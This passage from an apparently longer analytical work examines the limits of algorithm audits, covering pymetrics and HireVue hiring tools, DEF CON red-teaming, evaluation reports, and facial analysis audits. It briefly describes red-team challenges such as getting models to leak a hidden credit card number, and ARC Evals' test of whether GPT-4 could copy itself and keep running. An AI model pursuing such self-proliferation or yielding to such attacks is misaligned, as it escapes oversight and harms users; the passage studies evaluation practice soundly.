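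Some of these exclusions had legal reasons. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a 2021 paper by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, reports that pymetrics had been interested in studying combinations of race and gender. But the regulators did not recognise those combinations, and choosing a less accurate model to satisfy a standard outside the regulations could have led to a legal dispute.

The four Northeastern auditors shared authorship of the 2021 paper with four pymetrics employees. According to a footnote, the employees contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. The auditors had written the earlier final report alone and published it online with one technical section removed. The two sides produced the paper to spread the results more widely, and it was less independent of the company than the report. American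 financial auditors, by contrast, work under rules that forbid close relationships with their clients.

Both groups of critics focused on the audit's scope. Raji and colleagues argued that pymetrics had compromised the auditors' independence by helping to frame the questions. Sloane and colleagues cited the audit as an example of a wider problem, in which the developer limits an audit in advance to a narrow range of concerns, usually bias against legally protected groups. They wanted auditors to ask whether a hiring tool's basic assumptions were true, a question that an auditor who checks only that the tool works as intended would never reach. In their view, pymetrics's games relied on the idea that ability is innate and that tests can reveal it, which they traced to eugenics.

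Wilson and colleagues thought auditors should insist that companies state their criteria in advance, because otherwise nobody can tell what the audit is meant to establish. They are right that an auditor needs fixed criteria, but someone other than the company could choose them. Neither group of critics showed that the auditors' answer was wrong. The problem was that someone could accept every finding and still not know how pymetrics's models treated job applicants.

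The auditors had noticed part of this gap. The people in the test group had volunteered their demographic details, mostly while applying to pymetrics's earlier clients, and might not resemble the applicants for a new job. pymetrics supplied some reassuring data about the group. Wilson and colleagues also thought the yearly checks on real applicants were a reasonable safeguard, but they had not audited those checks.

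### The 2026 study of real applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed pymetrics's records of 4,197,168 real applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all the applications, the models recommended 58.3% of those from white candidates and 52.5% of those from Black candidates. The ratio of 0.90 is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published a similar pooled analysis and also found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under the rule.

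Pooling can hide a failure, as an invented example shows. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 480 of 800 (60%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Analyst job | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.93 |

The pooled ratio is well above 0.80, so the vendor passes. But the analyst job fails badly on its own. Its model would have recommended 40 more Black applicants if it had recommended them at the same rate as white applicants. The warehouse job has so many applicants that its equal rates hide this difference in the pooled ratio.

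Bommasani and colleagues argued that each position needs its own calculation, because the American guidelines apply to individual jobs. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

By this measure, 82 of the 772 positions they could assess for Black applicants (10.6%) had adverse impact. These positions tended to be popular and received 25.9% of Black candidates' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. If both groups had been recommended for the affected positions at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates would have gone forward.

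This result is compatible with the Northeastern audit, which measured something else. The auditors checked whether pymetrics's software applied the four-fifths rule to each model before release, using the company's test group. Pymetrics's own researchers, not the auditors, pooled results across employers. Bommasani and colleagues studied actual applicants after release and calculated a ratio for each position. Pymetrics used some models for several positions, so a model that passed once could later screen quite different groups of applicants.

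The software could therefore have done everything the auditors said it did even though many positions failed. The records begin more than a year before the audit, so some of the failures may involve older models. pymetrics claimed that it withdrew models that failed its yearly checks. Either the checks missed many of these cases or they caught them after many people had already applied, and the published totals fit both explanations.

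The auditors and pymetrics had also agreed not to examine adverse impact on groups defined by both race and gender, such as Black women. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against them as a group. That figure is large, but it isn't directly comparable with the 25.9% for all Black applicants, because splitting applicants into more groups makes it more likely that one of them will fall below 80% of the highest rate.

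The researchers also checked whether the same people kept being turned down, which the four-fifths rule doesn't cover. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, which was more than chance would predict.

A ratio below 0.80 is still only a reason to investigate. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether the rejected applicants would have been good at the jobs, or whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. About 60% of applicants had not stated their race, which the researchers thought made their totals too low. In *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune that pymetrics's owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment.

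In the 2026 study, as in the audit, pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily, had 30 days to review the results for confidential material, and could have the publication mention its efforts to fix any problems. But this time the researchers designed the study and decided what to ask. They also had far more data, so the comparison doesn't show how much choosing the question mattered. It does suggest that depending on a company's consent need not ruin an investigation if outsiders decide what to look for.

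A regulator can also set a poor question. Bommasani and colleagues write that the official guidance for New York's Local Law 144 appears to let a vendor combine applicants from several employers for its bias audit. An auditor who followed that guidance perfectly could miss the failures they found.

### The argument about large models in 2023

In August 2023, the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC extended their distrust of company-run audits to AI more broadly. Their *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* covers large-scale AI models as well as automated decisions about people, and explicitly mentions general-purpose language models. The groups released it just before the hacker conference DEF CON and called it an antidote to self-regulation.

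They rejected any system of rules that depends on voluntary compliance or leaves important parts of the process to industry. This included systems that rely mainly on auditing, "especially first-party (internal) or second-party (contracted vendors) auditing", an approach they said the big technology companies had increasingly embraced. They argued that such systems might look strong on paper but in practice tended to strengthen the largest companies, overburden small ones and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law.

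The framework is a short political document that offers no study of audits to support these claims. It also doesn't single out dangerous-capability tests, but applying it to them is a reasonable inference, since a developer that tests its own model, or pays a contractor to do so, is doing what the groups distrusted. Evidence on paid auditors from other industries supports their suspicion. It doesn't show that auditing weakens regulators, and after Enron the US Congress set up a board that strengthened the government's control over auditors.

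The groups still wanted audits, but not as the main safeguard. They proposed yearly assessments of civil rights and privacy after a system's release, with independent third-party audits by people who had full access to the system's programming interface and data. But companies would first have to prove to regulators that the system was not harmful, and the law would ban some uses outright, such as predictive policing.

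### The comparison with drug approval

They modeled proof before release on the approval of new medicines. An American drug company tests a compound on animals, then sends the results and detailed plans for human trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the agency agrees, the company runs three phases of trials. FDA reviewers then decide whether the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval.

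This comparison suggests that company money isn't the whole problem. Drug companies pay for the trials and generally organise them, yet the three groups held up the process as a guidepost. It is stricter than the pymetrics audit because of the regulator's role. The FDA can object to the plan before a trial starts, reviewers who don't work for the company judge the evidence, and the company cannot sell the drug if the evidence isn't good enough.

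Regulatory review alone doesn't make company-funded evidence trustworthy, because a reviewer who receives only the tests that the company chose to run may have the same blind spots as the company. Raji and colleagues criticised the FDA's handling of medical devices that use AI because the agency had largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks, which relied on limited historical data.

The comparison with medicines also fits general-purpose models less well. A drug company applies to sell a product for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure, and its trials can measure whether patients' blood pressure falls. A language model has no single stated use, and researchers cannot test its worst feared harms on volunteers. A regulator would therefore need to decide which harms to test for before it could judge any results. Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC acknowledged some of this, saying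 that they were not necessarily calling for an FDA for AI and that AI rules would have to be faster and more flexible.

### Who chooses and pays frontier evaluators

Not all frontier evaluators depend on developers for money. METR, the non-profit that grew out of ARC Evals, has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. The AI Security Institute is part of the British government and is publicly funded. Other evaluators work under commercial contracts, as HireVue's auditor did. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned that audit and controlled its scope. Six AI companies have agreed with the White House to engage outside auditors by the end of 2026, and the companies will hire those auditors themselves.

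Refusing payment removes the conflict of interest that the environmental trial measured, but not the one seen in car inspections, where owners stopped going to strict stations. The developer controls access before release, so it might not invite back an unpaid evaluator who publishes harsh findings. For an organisation that exists to test the newest models, losing access could be worse than losing a fee. This is an inference from other industries, and confirming it would require a record of which evaluators were invited back and after what findings.

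Evaluators usually have more say over the question than the pymetrics auditors had. A group that specialises in cyberattacks, for example, will design its own tasks, and METR built its reputation on tests it designed itself. But the developer still decides which specialists to invite, and its safety policy usually names the dangers it considers serious. A risk that is missing from the policy and outside the specialties of the invited groups can go without an outside test before release, even if every evaluator is honest and unpaid.

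The remedies Raji and colleagues proposed would apply fairly directly to frontier AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign evaluators to each model and add risks the developer had left out. But evaluators are scarce, as the GovAI researchers pointed out, so a public body couldn't assign work very freely. If evaluators rotated regularly, a developer would soon run out of new ones, and each would need time to learn its systems. Having two groups test the same model would be easier to arrange, provided the developer did not choose both.

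## Limited tests presented as general approval

An auditor's findings apply only to what the auditor tested, no matter who chose the question. The client's press office wants a claim short enough for a headline, and it can broaden the claim without inventing a finding, by leaving out details. Few customers will check the report for what was left out.

Something close to this happened in January 2021, when HireVue announced the results of an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). HireVue's software scores job applicants for more than 700 companies, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. The company's reputation needed repair because some of its models had scored people partly on how their faces moved, EPIC had complained about it to the FTC, and an ethics expert had resigned from its advisory board. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil,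 wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a critical book about algorithms.

### What ORCAA examined

ORCAA's eight-page *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) summarises the audit, which covered a single use of HireVue's software: ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, including college students. Applicants answered interview questions on a webcam and played psychometric games. HireVue's algorithms turned the results into scores for eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

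ORCAA wrote on the first page that its audit was not comprehensive. It left out HireVue's custom assessments, which predict something a particular employer cares about, such as sales. ORCAA encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case, and warned that the one they chose was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business. It also checked whether the algorithms gave applicants the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given them, which doesn't show whether high scorers turn out to be good employees.

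ORCAA described its method as an extended conversation. Its staff asked HireVue's teams, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants how the assessment might fail. They then sorted these concerns by seriousness with HireVue, read the company's documents on how it built and tested its models, and agreed on a list of remedies.

Conversations can reveal problems that an inspection of code would miss. HireVue had been setting aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because the recordings seemed to contain too little for the algorithm. An analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority applicants more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring short answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often it set videos aside. ORCAA gave no figures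 for how those applicants then scored. It also relied on HireVue's account of which remedies were complete, and said it had not independently checked any of them.

### What HireVue announced

HireVue's press release (2021) quoted ORCAA's main finding, that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA's sentence began "The assessments", meaning the ready-made ones it had studied. HireVue replaced "The" with "[HireVue]", so the finding seemed to cover everything the company sold. Zuloaga (2021), HireVue's chief data scientist, quoted the sentence the same day in *Industry leadership*, a post on the company's website, with "HireVue" inside the quotation marks and no brackets.

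Both announcements also called the case "representative", although ORCAA had warned that it might not be. Neither mentioned that ORCAA had excluded custom assessments or had taken the remedies on trust. HireVue did say in the next sentence of the press release that the audit concerned an assessment for early-career candidates, and it linked to the report, but VentureBeat found that readers had to sign a legal agreement first.

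Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, soon argued in Fast Company that HireVue cared more about "favorable press than legitimate introspection". In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, he said that HireVue had misrepresented the audit, which he called highly limited because ORCAA had not independently analysed HireVue's data or directly tested its models. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors AI systems for bias, said that turning ORCAA's careful analysis into marketing material undermined the legitimacy of the whole field.

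HireVue rejected this. Zuloaga told The Markup that the company had been open to any kind of audit, including one of its overall process, but that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use. She said HireVue had not limited the auditors' access. She considered the case representative because it overlapped substantially with the assessments most HireVue candidates take. The company also pointed out that it had published the report and named the specific scenario in its press release. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, told VentureBeat that he was proud of the outcome and denied that the company had mischaracterised anything.

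Zuloaga may be right about the overlap, since HireVue knows its own business better than ORCAA did. But HireVue could have made that claim itself and given some numbers. Instead, it put "representative" next to a quotation from the auditor, which let readers assume the auditor agreed. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit.

Engler also slightly overstated what the report said, but in the opposite direction from HireVue. He wrote that by ORCAA's own account the audit was not representative of HireVue's models, when ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily" representative.

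ORCAA deserves some of the blame for how easily its finding spread. The phrase "work as advertised" was its own, and it was well suited to marketing. An auditor can reasonably test a product against its advertising, but ORCAA did not list the advertised claims it had in mind. In its next finding, it wrote that HireVue ensures that "every assessment" meets the main legal standard for fair hiring, although it had studied only one kind. It ended by praising HireVue for volunteering, which it took as evidence that the company cared about fairness. HireVue would have found it much harder to quote the conclusion without the limits if ORCAA had put both in the same sentence.

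Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, suggested to VentureBeat that people who disliked how HireVue released the results should look at the lack of legal standards for audits. His point is partly fair, but a company can quote a sentence accurately without legal standards.

Some readers did learn about the audit's limits. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, written for human-resources managers, noted that the audit was not comprehensive, though it repeated the word "representative". ORCAA's website carries a more generous verdict from Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, which called HireVue an example for other businesses because it seemed sincere about AI ethics. The Fortune article thus judged the company's character, while the audit's finding was about one set of assessments.

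The announcement fits the definition of audit-washing, though it is a mild case. An employer who read only the quotation would have believed that ORCAA had cleared HireVue's assessments in general, which it had not. Three months later, HireVue (2021) announced a second audit, by Landers Workforce Science, under the headline that it "affirms the scientific foundation" of the company's assessments. The auditor was more guarded, saying that HireVue in general met or exceeded industry standards for creating such assessments and that the audit had exposed no weaknesses that "critically undermine" its approach. This wording does not rule out less serious weaknesses.

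Part of the trouble is that people used the word "audit" for both ORCAA's conversations and the Northeastern team's inspection of pymetrics's code. In HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), Ryan Carrier, whose organisation ForHumanity trains people to certify AI systems, said that neither was an audit and called such work "a consulting gig". Companies and governments soon adopted an even looser term for large language models.

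### Red-teaming at DEF CON

In May 2023 the White House announced that leading developers would let the public red-team their models at DEF CON that August. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part. They tested models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

Researchers from Data & Society attended the event and described it in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, an October 2023 policy brief by Friedler, Singh and colleagues. Participants had 50 minutes at a time to attempt any of 21 challenges that the organisers had set in advance. These included getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, say that some group of people was less valuable than others, or claim to be a licensed therapist. Participants submitted their best attempts, and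 judges decided whether the model had failed.

Friedler and colleagues counted more than 1,000 submissions for each challenge and wrote that judges accepted about half of all submissions. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* gives a total of 2,702 submissions, so the two sources must have counted different things. ITPro Today also reports that judges accepted 76% of attempts to produce faulty maths and 45% of attempts to produce false legal information, and that participants found it rather hard to make the chatbots break their own rules.

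These results don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the participants were trying to cause failures and chose which attempts to submit. A company could still quote a reassuring sentence from them, or a critic an alarming one. The participants also worked from a fixed list of 21 known problems, so, as Friedler and colleagues pointed out, they could not discover a problem that nobody had thought of. Some participants felt that the exercise therefore wasn't red-teaming at all.

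The brief said that red-teaming worked best when everyone could agree on what counted as a failure, as with the credit card number. It said that red-teaming worked badly when people could dispute the outcome, as with fairness, and when someone meant it as a "seal of approval", since a test can show only how a system responds to the prompts people tried. A narrow, well-defined challenge gives the clearest result but leaves the most untested, so the results that are easiest to advertise are among the least able to support a general claim of safety.

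Friedler and colleagues warned of a possible misuse but did not name a company that had presented the DEF CON results as approval. They found the event unusually open. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023), in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*, credited it with letting students and community advocates try work that had mostly been done by specialists inside companies. They worried about how much others were relying on red-teaming. They noted that it was the first accountability measure in the voluntary commitments the White House had just obtained, and called it "at best only part of the puzzle". Red-teaming could not, for example, protect people's privacy or guarantee them a human alternative to an automated decision.

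The organisers tried a different design the following year. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 hackers tested a single model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. They had no fixed list of challenges. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, from CSET, explains that they looked for flaws missing from the model card, a document that sets out what a model is for and how well it works. A panel that included the model's own safety staff paid for convincing submissions and decided how to correct the documentation. The hackers therefore tested the developer's published claims as well as the model, and a successful attack made those claims more accurate. A similar exercise at HireVue might have led someone to challenge the word "representative".

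### Red-teaming as a stamp

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six published red-teaming exercises: the DEF CON event and tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The work described as red-teaming varied widely in length. Crowdsourced testers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harmful output because it was easy to produce, so harder problems may have gone untested.

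All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The organisers of only three published specific examples of what testers found. One of those three also released its full set of 38,961 attacks, which other developers could use on their own models. The companies often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders had trouble judging whether a problem had gone away. Feffer and colleagues feared that red-teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company says it has done some and leaves it at that. They thought treating it as a cure for every risk came close to security theatre, meaning precautions that make people feel safer without protecting them much.

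The absence of any cancelled release is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the models were already public and fixing a flaw is often better than abandoning a product. Feffer and colleagues also had only public information, and acknowledged that companies might be doing good work privately. In every case, red-teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Their evidence therefore supports criticism of how companies report red-teaming more strongly than criticism of the red-teaming itself. If a company does not say what its red team tried, how long it had or what happened to the findings, outsiders cannot tell a six-month investigation from an afternoon's work.

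Practitioners have also complained about how the term "red-teaming" is used. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events. A cybersecurity specialist told them that much of what AI companies called red-teaming was scanning for ordinary problems that they should have dealt with before release. In his field, red teams look for what nobody has considered, including weaknesses in an organisation's staff and procedures. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly criticises AI red teams for still focusing narrowly on technical flaws in models.

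An industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues that good evaluations of generative models did not yet exist, so red-teaming had to make up for the lack, and "red-teaming is our evaluation to some extent". That is an understandable way to run a safety team, but it helps explain how a method for finding flaws came to be used as evidence that a product was safe. Developers now present red-teaming as "proof of their public responsibility", as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) puts it, while the public knows very little about how it is done.

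The interviews by Singh and colleagues also showed that people at the events they studied could test systems companies had already built, but had no say in systems still in development. A company could truthfully announce that thousands of members of the public had tested its model, and readers might assume that those people had some influence over whether it was released or what it was for.

### The outside test of GPT-4

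OpenAI's GPT-4 is a closer comparison to the HireVue audit, because a reputable outside group, ARC Evals (now called METR), tested the model before its release in March 2023. To test for self-proliferation, ARC Evals connected the model to a program that let it run code and hand tasks to copies of itself. The group then investigated whether the model could keep itself running if it started with a little money and a cloud server.

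OpenAI reported the result in GPT-4's system card, a document about the model's risks and how they were tested. It described the experiments as preliminary and said that the versions ARC Evals tested had been ineffective at replicating themselves. OpenAI explained that ARC Evals had not tested the final version or given the model extra training for the task, and would need to do both before anyone could make a reliable judgement. The company also said that taking part in its red-teaming did not mean endorsing its release plans.

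OpenAI was far more careful than HireVue had been in its press release, since it put the main technical limits next to the finding. People still came to think of METR as an auditor. METR eventually clarified that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything, and that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, which it had also tested. It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations.

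METR's reasons had more to do with its arrangement with the companies than with the tasks. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that its results would affect the decision to release. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

People can mistake a limited test for an audit even if the developer describes the test fairly. Those who know how audits work in other industries take an outside group's name as a sign of independence and oversight, and a caveat about extra training doesn't correct that impression. FTC officials had created a similar misunderstanding about Google's privacy assessments by making promises, but the confusion over GPT-4 seems to have arisen without any. METR could correct the confusion because it was willing to make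 its own work sound less important, which a firm that sells audits would have less reason to do.

### What evaluation reports leave out

Evaluation reports most often lack the kind of facts that METR supplied later. For *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Reuel and colleagues read 20 reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and February 2025. Developers wrote 13 and outside testers wrote seven. The outside testers were METR, the research group Apollo Research, and the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. Staufer and colleagues scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it covered various items. The scores measured only disclosure, so a report could get full marks for frankly describing a poor evaluation.

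| What the report could disclose | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations of the evaluation | 1.30 |
| What the testers evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they did it | 1.15 |
| Who the testers were | 0.75 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 |
| How the developer chose and paid them, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

Eighteen of the 20 reports mentioned limitations, which is better than the HireVue case might suggest, but many did so only briefly. The outside testers were more thorough than the developers. Five of the seven outside reports got full marks for limitations, compared with three of the developers' 13. All five model or system cards in the sample, the documents that journalists and customers are most likely to see, got the middle score. One OpenAI system card from 2024 discussed limits on what the company had evaluated, such as the difficulty of testing with classified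 information, but no substantial limits of the procedures themselves.

These numbers are small, and a long research paper has more room for caveats than a card does. But this is the pattern one would expect if developers' accounts tend to omit qualifications that testers include.

The outside testers did worse on the bottom row of the table, which covers how the developer chose the testers, their contracts and their conflicts of interest. Only three reports contained anything on these subjects. Developers wrote all three, and the details mostly concerned people they had hired to attempt the same tasks as the model, for comparison. None of the seven outside reports scored above zero. Someone who read only one of those reports would not learn whether the tester was a paid contractor or whether the company could stop it from publishing. The testers may have had nothing to hide, though. METR,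 for example, takes no fee for its evaluations.

No report in the sample stated when its findings would expire. Developers retrain models and connect them to new tools, and people can keep citing a result long after the tested version is gone. A hiring vendor can make the same mistake by advertising an old audit of a model it has since changed. Staufer and colleagues proposed that testers name in advance the changes that would make a result obsolete, such as substantial further training.

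This would be one entry on an "audit card", a checklist of context that could accompany any evaluation or form part of a system card. Testers would also have to justify their methods and state their assumptions. Staufer and colleagues admitted that a developer could fill in the checklist inaccurately, and the extra work would burden small organisations most. A completed card would still make a misleading summary easier to catch, because a journalist could compare the two in a few minutes.

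A statement of a test's limits would help only if people read it. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts, including people who design evaluations and people who advise on policy. Some said that policymakers, who are short of time and technical knowledge, often read evaluation reports only at a high level, and that other evaluators use the reports more. The limits therefore tend to reach other evaluators, who would have guessed them anyway. This is a good reason to put the most important limits in the sentence that announces the result.

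The newest report in the sample dates from February 2025, so the scores do not cover system cards for models released since then. Anyone can apply the same test to a newer card by checking whether it states which version the outside testers examined, how long they had, what they could not examine and whether they were free to publish their findings.

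## Companies that improve only on what is tested

Once a test is published, a company knows which numbers people will look at next time, however carefully the testers state the test's limits. If the company then works on those numbers and little else, customers may mistake its progress on the next test for general progress. The best record of this comes from audits of facial analysis software between 2017 and 2019, because the auditors went back and measured what had changed. They chose the question themselves, used services that any customer could buy, and publicly named the companies.

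### The first facial analysis audit

In 2017 several companies sold software that labelled a photograph of a face as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three of these products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++).

Existing collections of test photographs were poorly suited to comparing groups. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two, in which 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin. They then built a new benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations lay towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist placed each person on the six-type Fitzpatrick skin scale, and the auditors counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker.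 The portraits should have been easy for the software, since most people faced the camera in reasonable light.

| Faces given the wrong sex, 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

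A company could have used the bottom row to advertise accuracy of around 90%. But darker-skinned women, who made up 21% of the benchmark, accounted for more than 60% of each product's errors. Differences in photo quality between countries did not fully explain this, because the pattern was much the same in the South African portraits, which were sharp and consistent.

The paper lists Gebru's employer as Microsoft Research, so the audit was not strictly third-party for Microsoft, one of the three companies audited. This does not appear to have helped the company. Its software had the lowest overall error rate, but it mislabelled one in five darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

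### What the named companies fixed

The auditors sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018. All three released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the others after about six months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the gap in error rates between each product's worst and best groups.

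| Gap in percentage points | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |

Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies. Overall error rates fell too, so the improvement did not come from making the software worse for everyone else. Amazon's software still mislabelled 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, while neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

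Amazon and Kairos are a poor control group because nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have been improving too. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because it was promoting its software to police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Still, IBM and Microsoft both cited *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. It seems very unlikely that three companies would have made such large changes within months if nobody had published the figures.

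IBM also published its own figure, an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its replica of the benchmark. The follow-up audit measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. That threshold may be sensible for some customers, but someone who read only IBM's figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

### What they left alone

In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) examined tasks beyond the one that had embarrassed the companies. Buolamwini was also a co-author, so the people who had run the first two audits were now examining the limits of their own method. Four of the six authors worked at Google, a competitor of the companies they tested.

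In October 2019 they tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. The first audit had named Microsoft and the second had named Amazon, but neither had covered Clarifai. The test covered five tasks and used photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. The table again shows the gap between the best and worst groups, this time in accuracy.

| Gap in percentage points | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
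|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling sex | 0.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 |
| Guessing age | 29.5 | 29.1 | 11.2 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.9 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| Spotting a smile | 8.0 | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Finding the face | 4.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The first row is good news for public audits. Amazon's gap in labelling sex was half a point, down from 31 points a year earlier, before Raji and Buolamwini published their results. The two figures come from different photographs, and the companies may have trained on some of the celebrity pictures, which are very common. But the improvement seems to have extended beyond the 1,270 parliamentarians. At Clarifai, which nobody had named, the gap was still 19 points.

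When guessing age, however, Microsoft's and Amazon's products were both about 29 percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for the group they served best. Raji and colleagues wrote that this "may imply" that outside audits give companies a reason to improve only on the tasks that are publicly audited.

They were right to hedge. Nobody had measured the age gaps before, so the gaps might have been shrinking. Clarifai, which neither audit had covered, had a smaller gap, although its guesses were poor for everyone. The lighter-skinned women were also 32 on average and the darker-skinned men 41, which makes an age test hard to interpret. Amazon's software detected smiles best on darker-skinned women. The results are consistent with companies improving selectively, but they depend heavily on a single task.

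A larger study gives another reason not to generalise from the first row. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested how well 189 algorithms could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. A false match can make an innocent person a suspect, and police cannot judge that risk from a company's progress in labelling faces as male or female.

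### Why a good score cannot justify deployment

Some American proposals to restrict or ban facial recognition treated audits like *Gender Shades* as a way of certifying products. Raji and colleagues objected to this use of their work because they thought an audit should "expose blind spots rather than validate performance". A bad result could be a reason to delay or stop deployment, but a good one could not justify it on its own.

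The reason is partly logical. A product that fails darker-skinned women has a fault whatever its other scores are, but one that does well for four groups on one task may still fail a fifth group or a second task. For example, a face check locked some transgender Uber drivers out of their accounts. The audits could not have predicted this, because they sorted everyone into male and female, as the products did.

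The audited task may also be harmful in itself. Software that guesses people's sex from their appearance can reinforce stereotypes and leaves out people who are neither men nor women, even when it scores well. Auditors who reward companies for making such software more accurate risk making the task seem acceptable.

Auditors also learn little from scores about how a company built its product. Raji and colleagues looked up the celebrities that Clarifai's and Microsoft's products could name. Of those whose ethnicity they could find, 75% of Clarifai's were white and 8% were Black, compared with 37% and 21% of Microsoft's. Amazon did not publish its list. An accuracy test on 80 celebrities, chosen to balance the groups, would have missed this difference. Raji and colleagues therefore wanted auditors to examine companies' procedures as well as their results. They cited research from Australia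 and Malaysia, where companies paid more tax after auditors had examined their procedures.

An audit can itself do harm. A balanced benchmark needs enough pictures of people who seldom appear in existing collections, which puts more of the privacy risk on those people. For one benchmark of celebrity faces, photographs of Black celebrities in the source collection were twice as likely to be included as photographs of white ones, and none of the celebrities had agreed to it. Companies looking for more varied faces have gone much further. IBM built a dataset from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them, and one startup signed a deal with Zimbabwe's government to collect the faces of millions of citizens.

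Companies can also respond to a bad audit by making the next one harder. IBM removed facial recognition from its public service in September 2019, and Kairos put its product behind an expensive paywall. This kept some developers from using flawed software, but business customers might still use it, and auditors could no longer easily test it.

Hiring more independent auditors would not solve these problems. IBM and Megvii had no say in the design of *Gender Shades*, but they still learned from it which task and which groups they would be judged on. Any auditor with limited time has to choose what to test, and can expect the company to fix that first.

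### The 2023 brief on general-purpose AI

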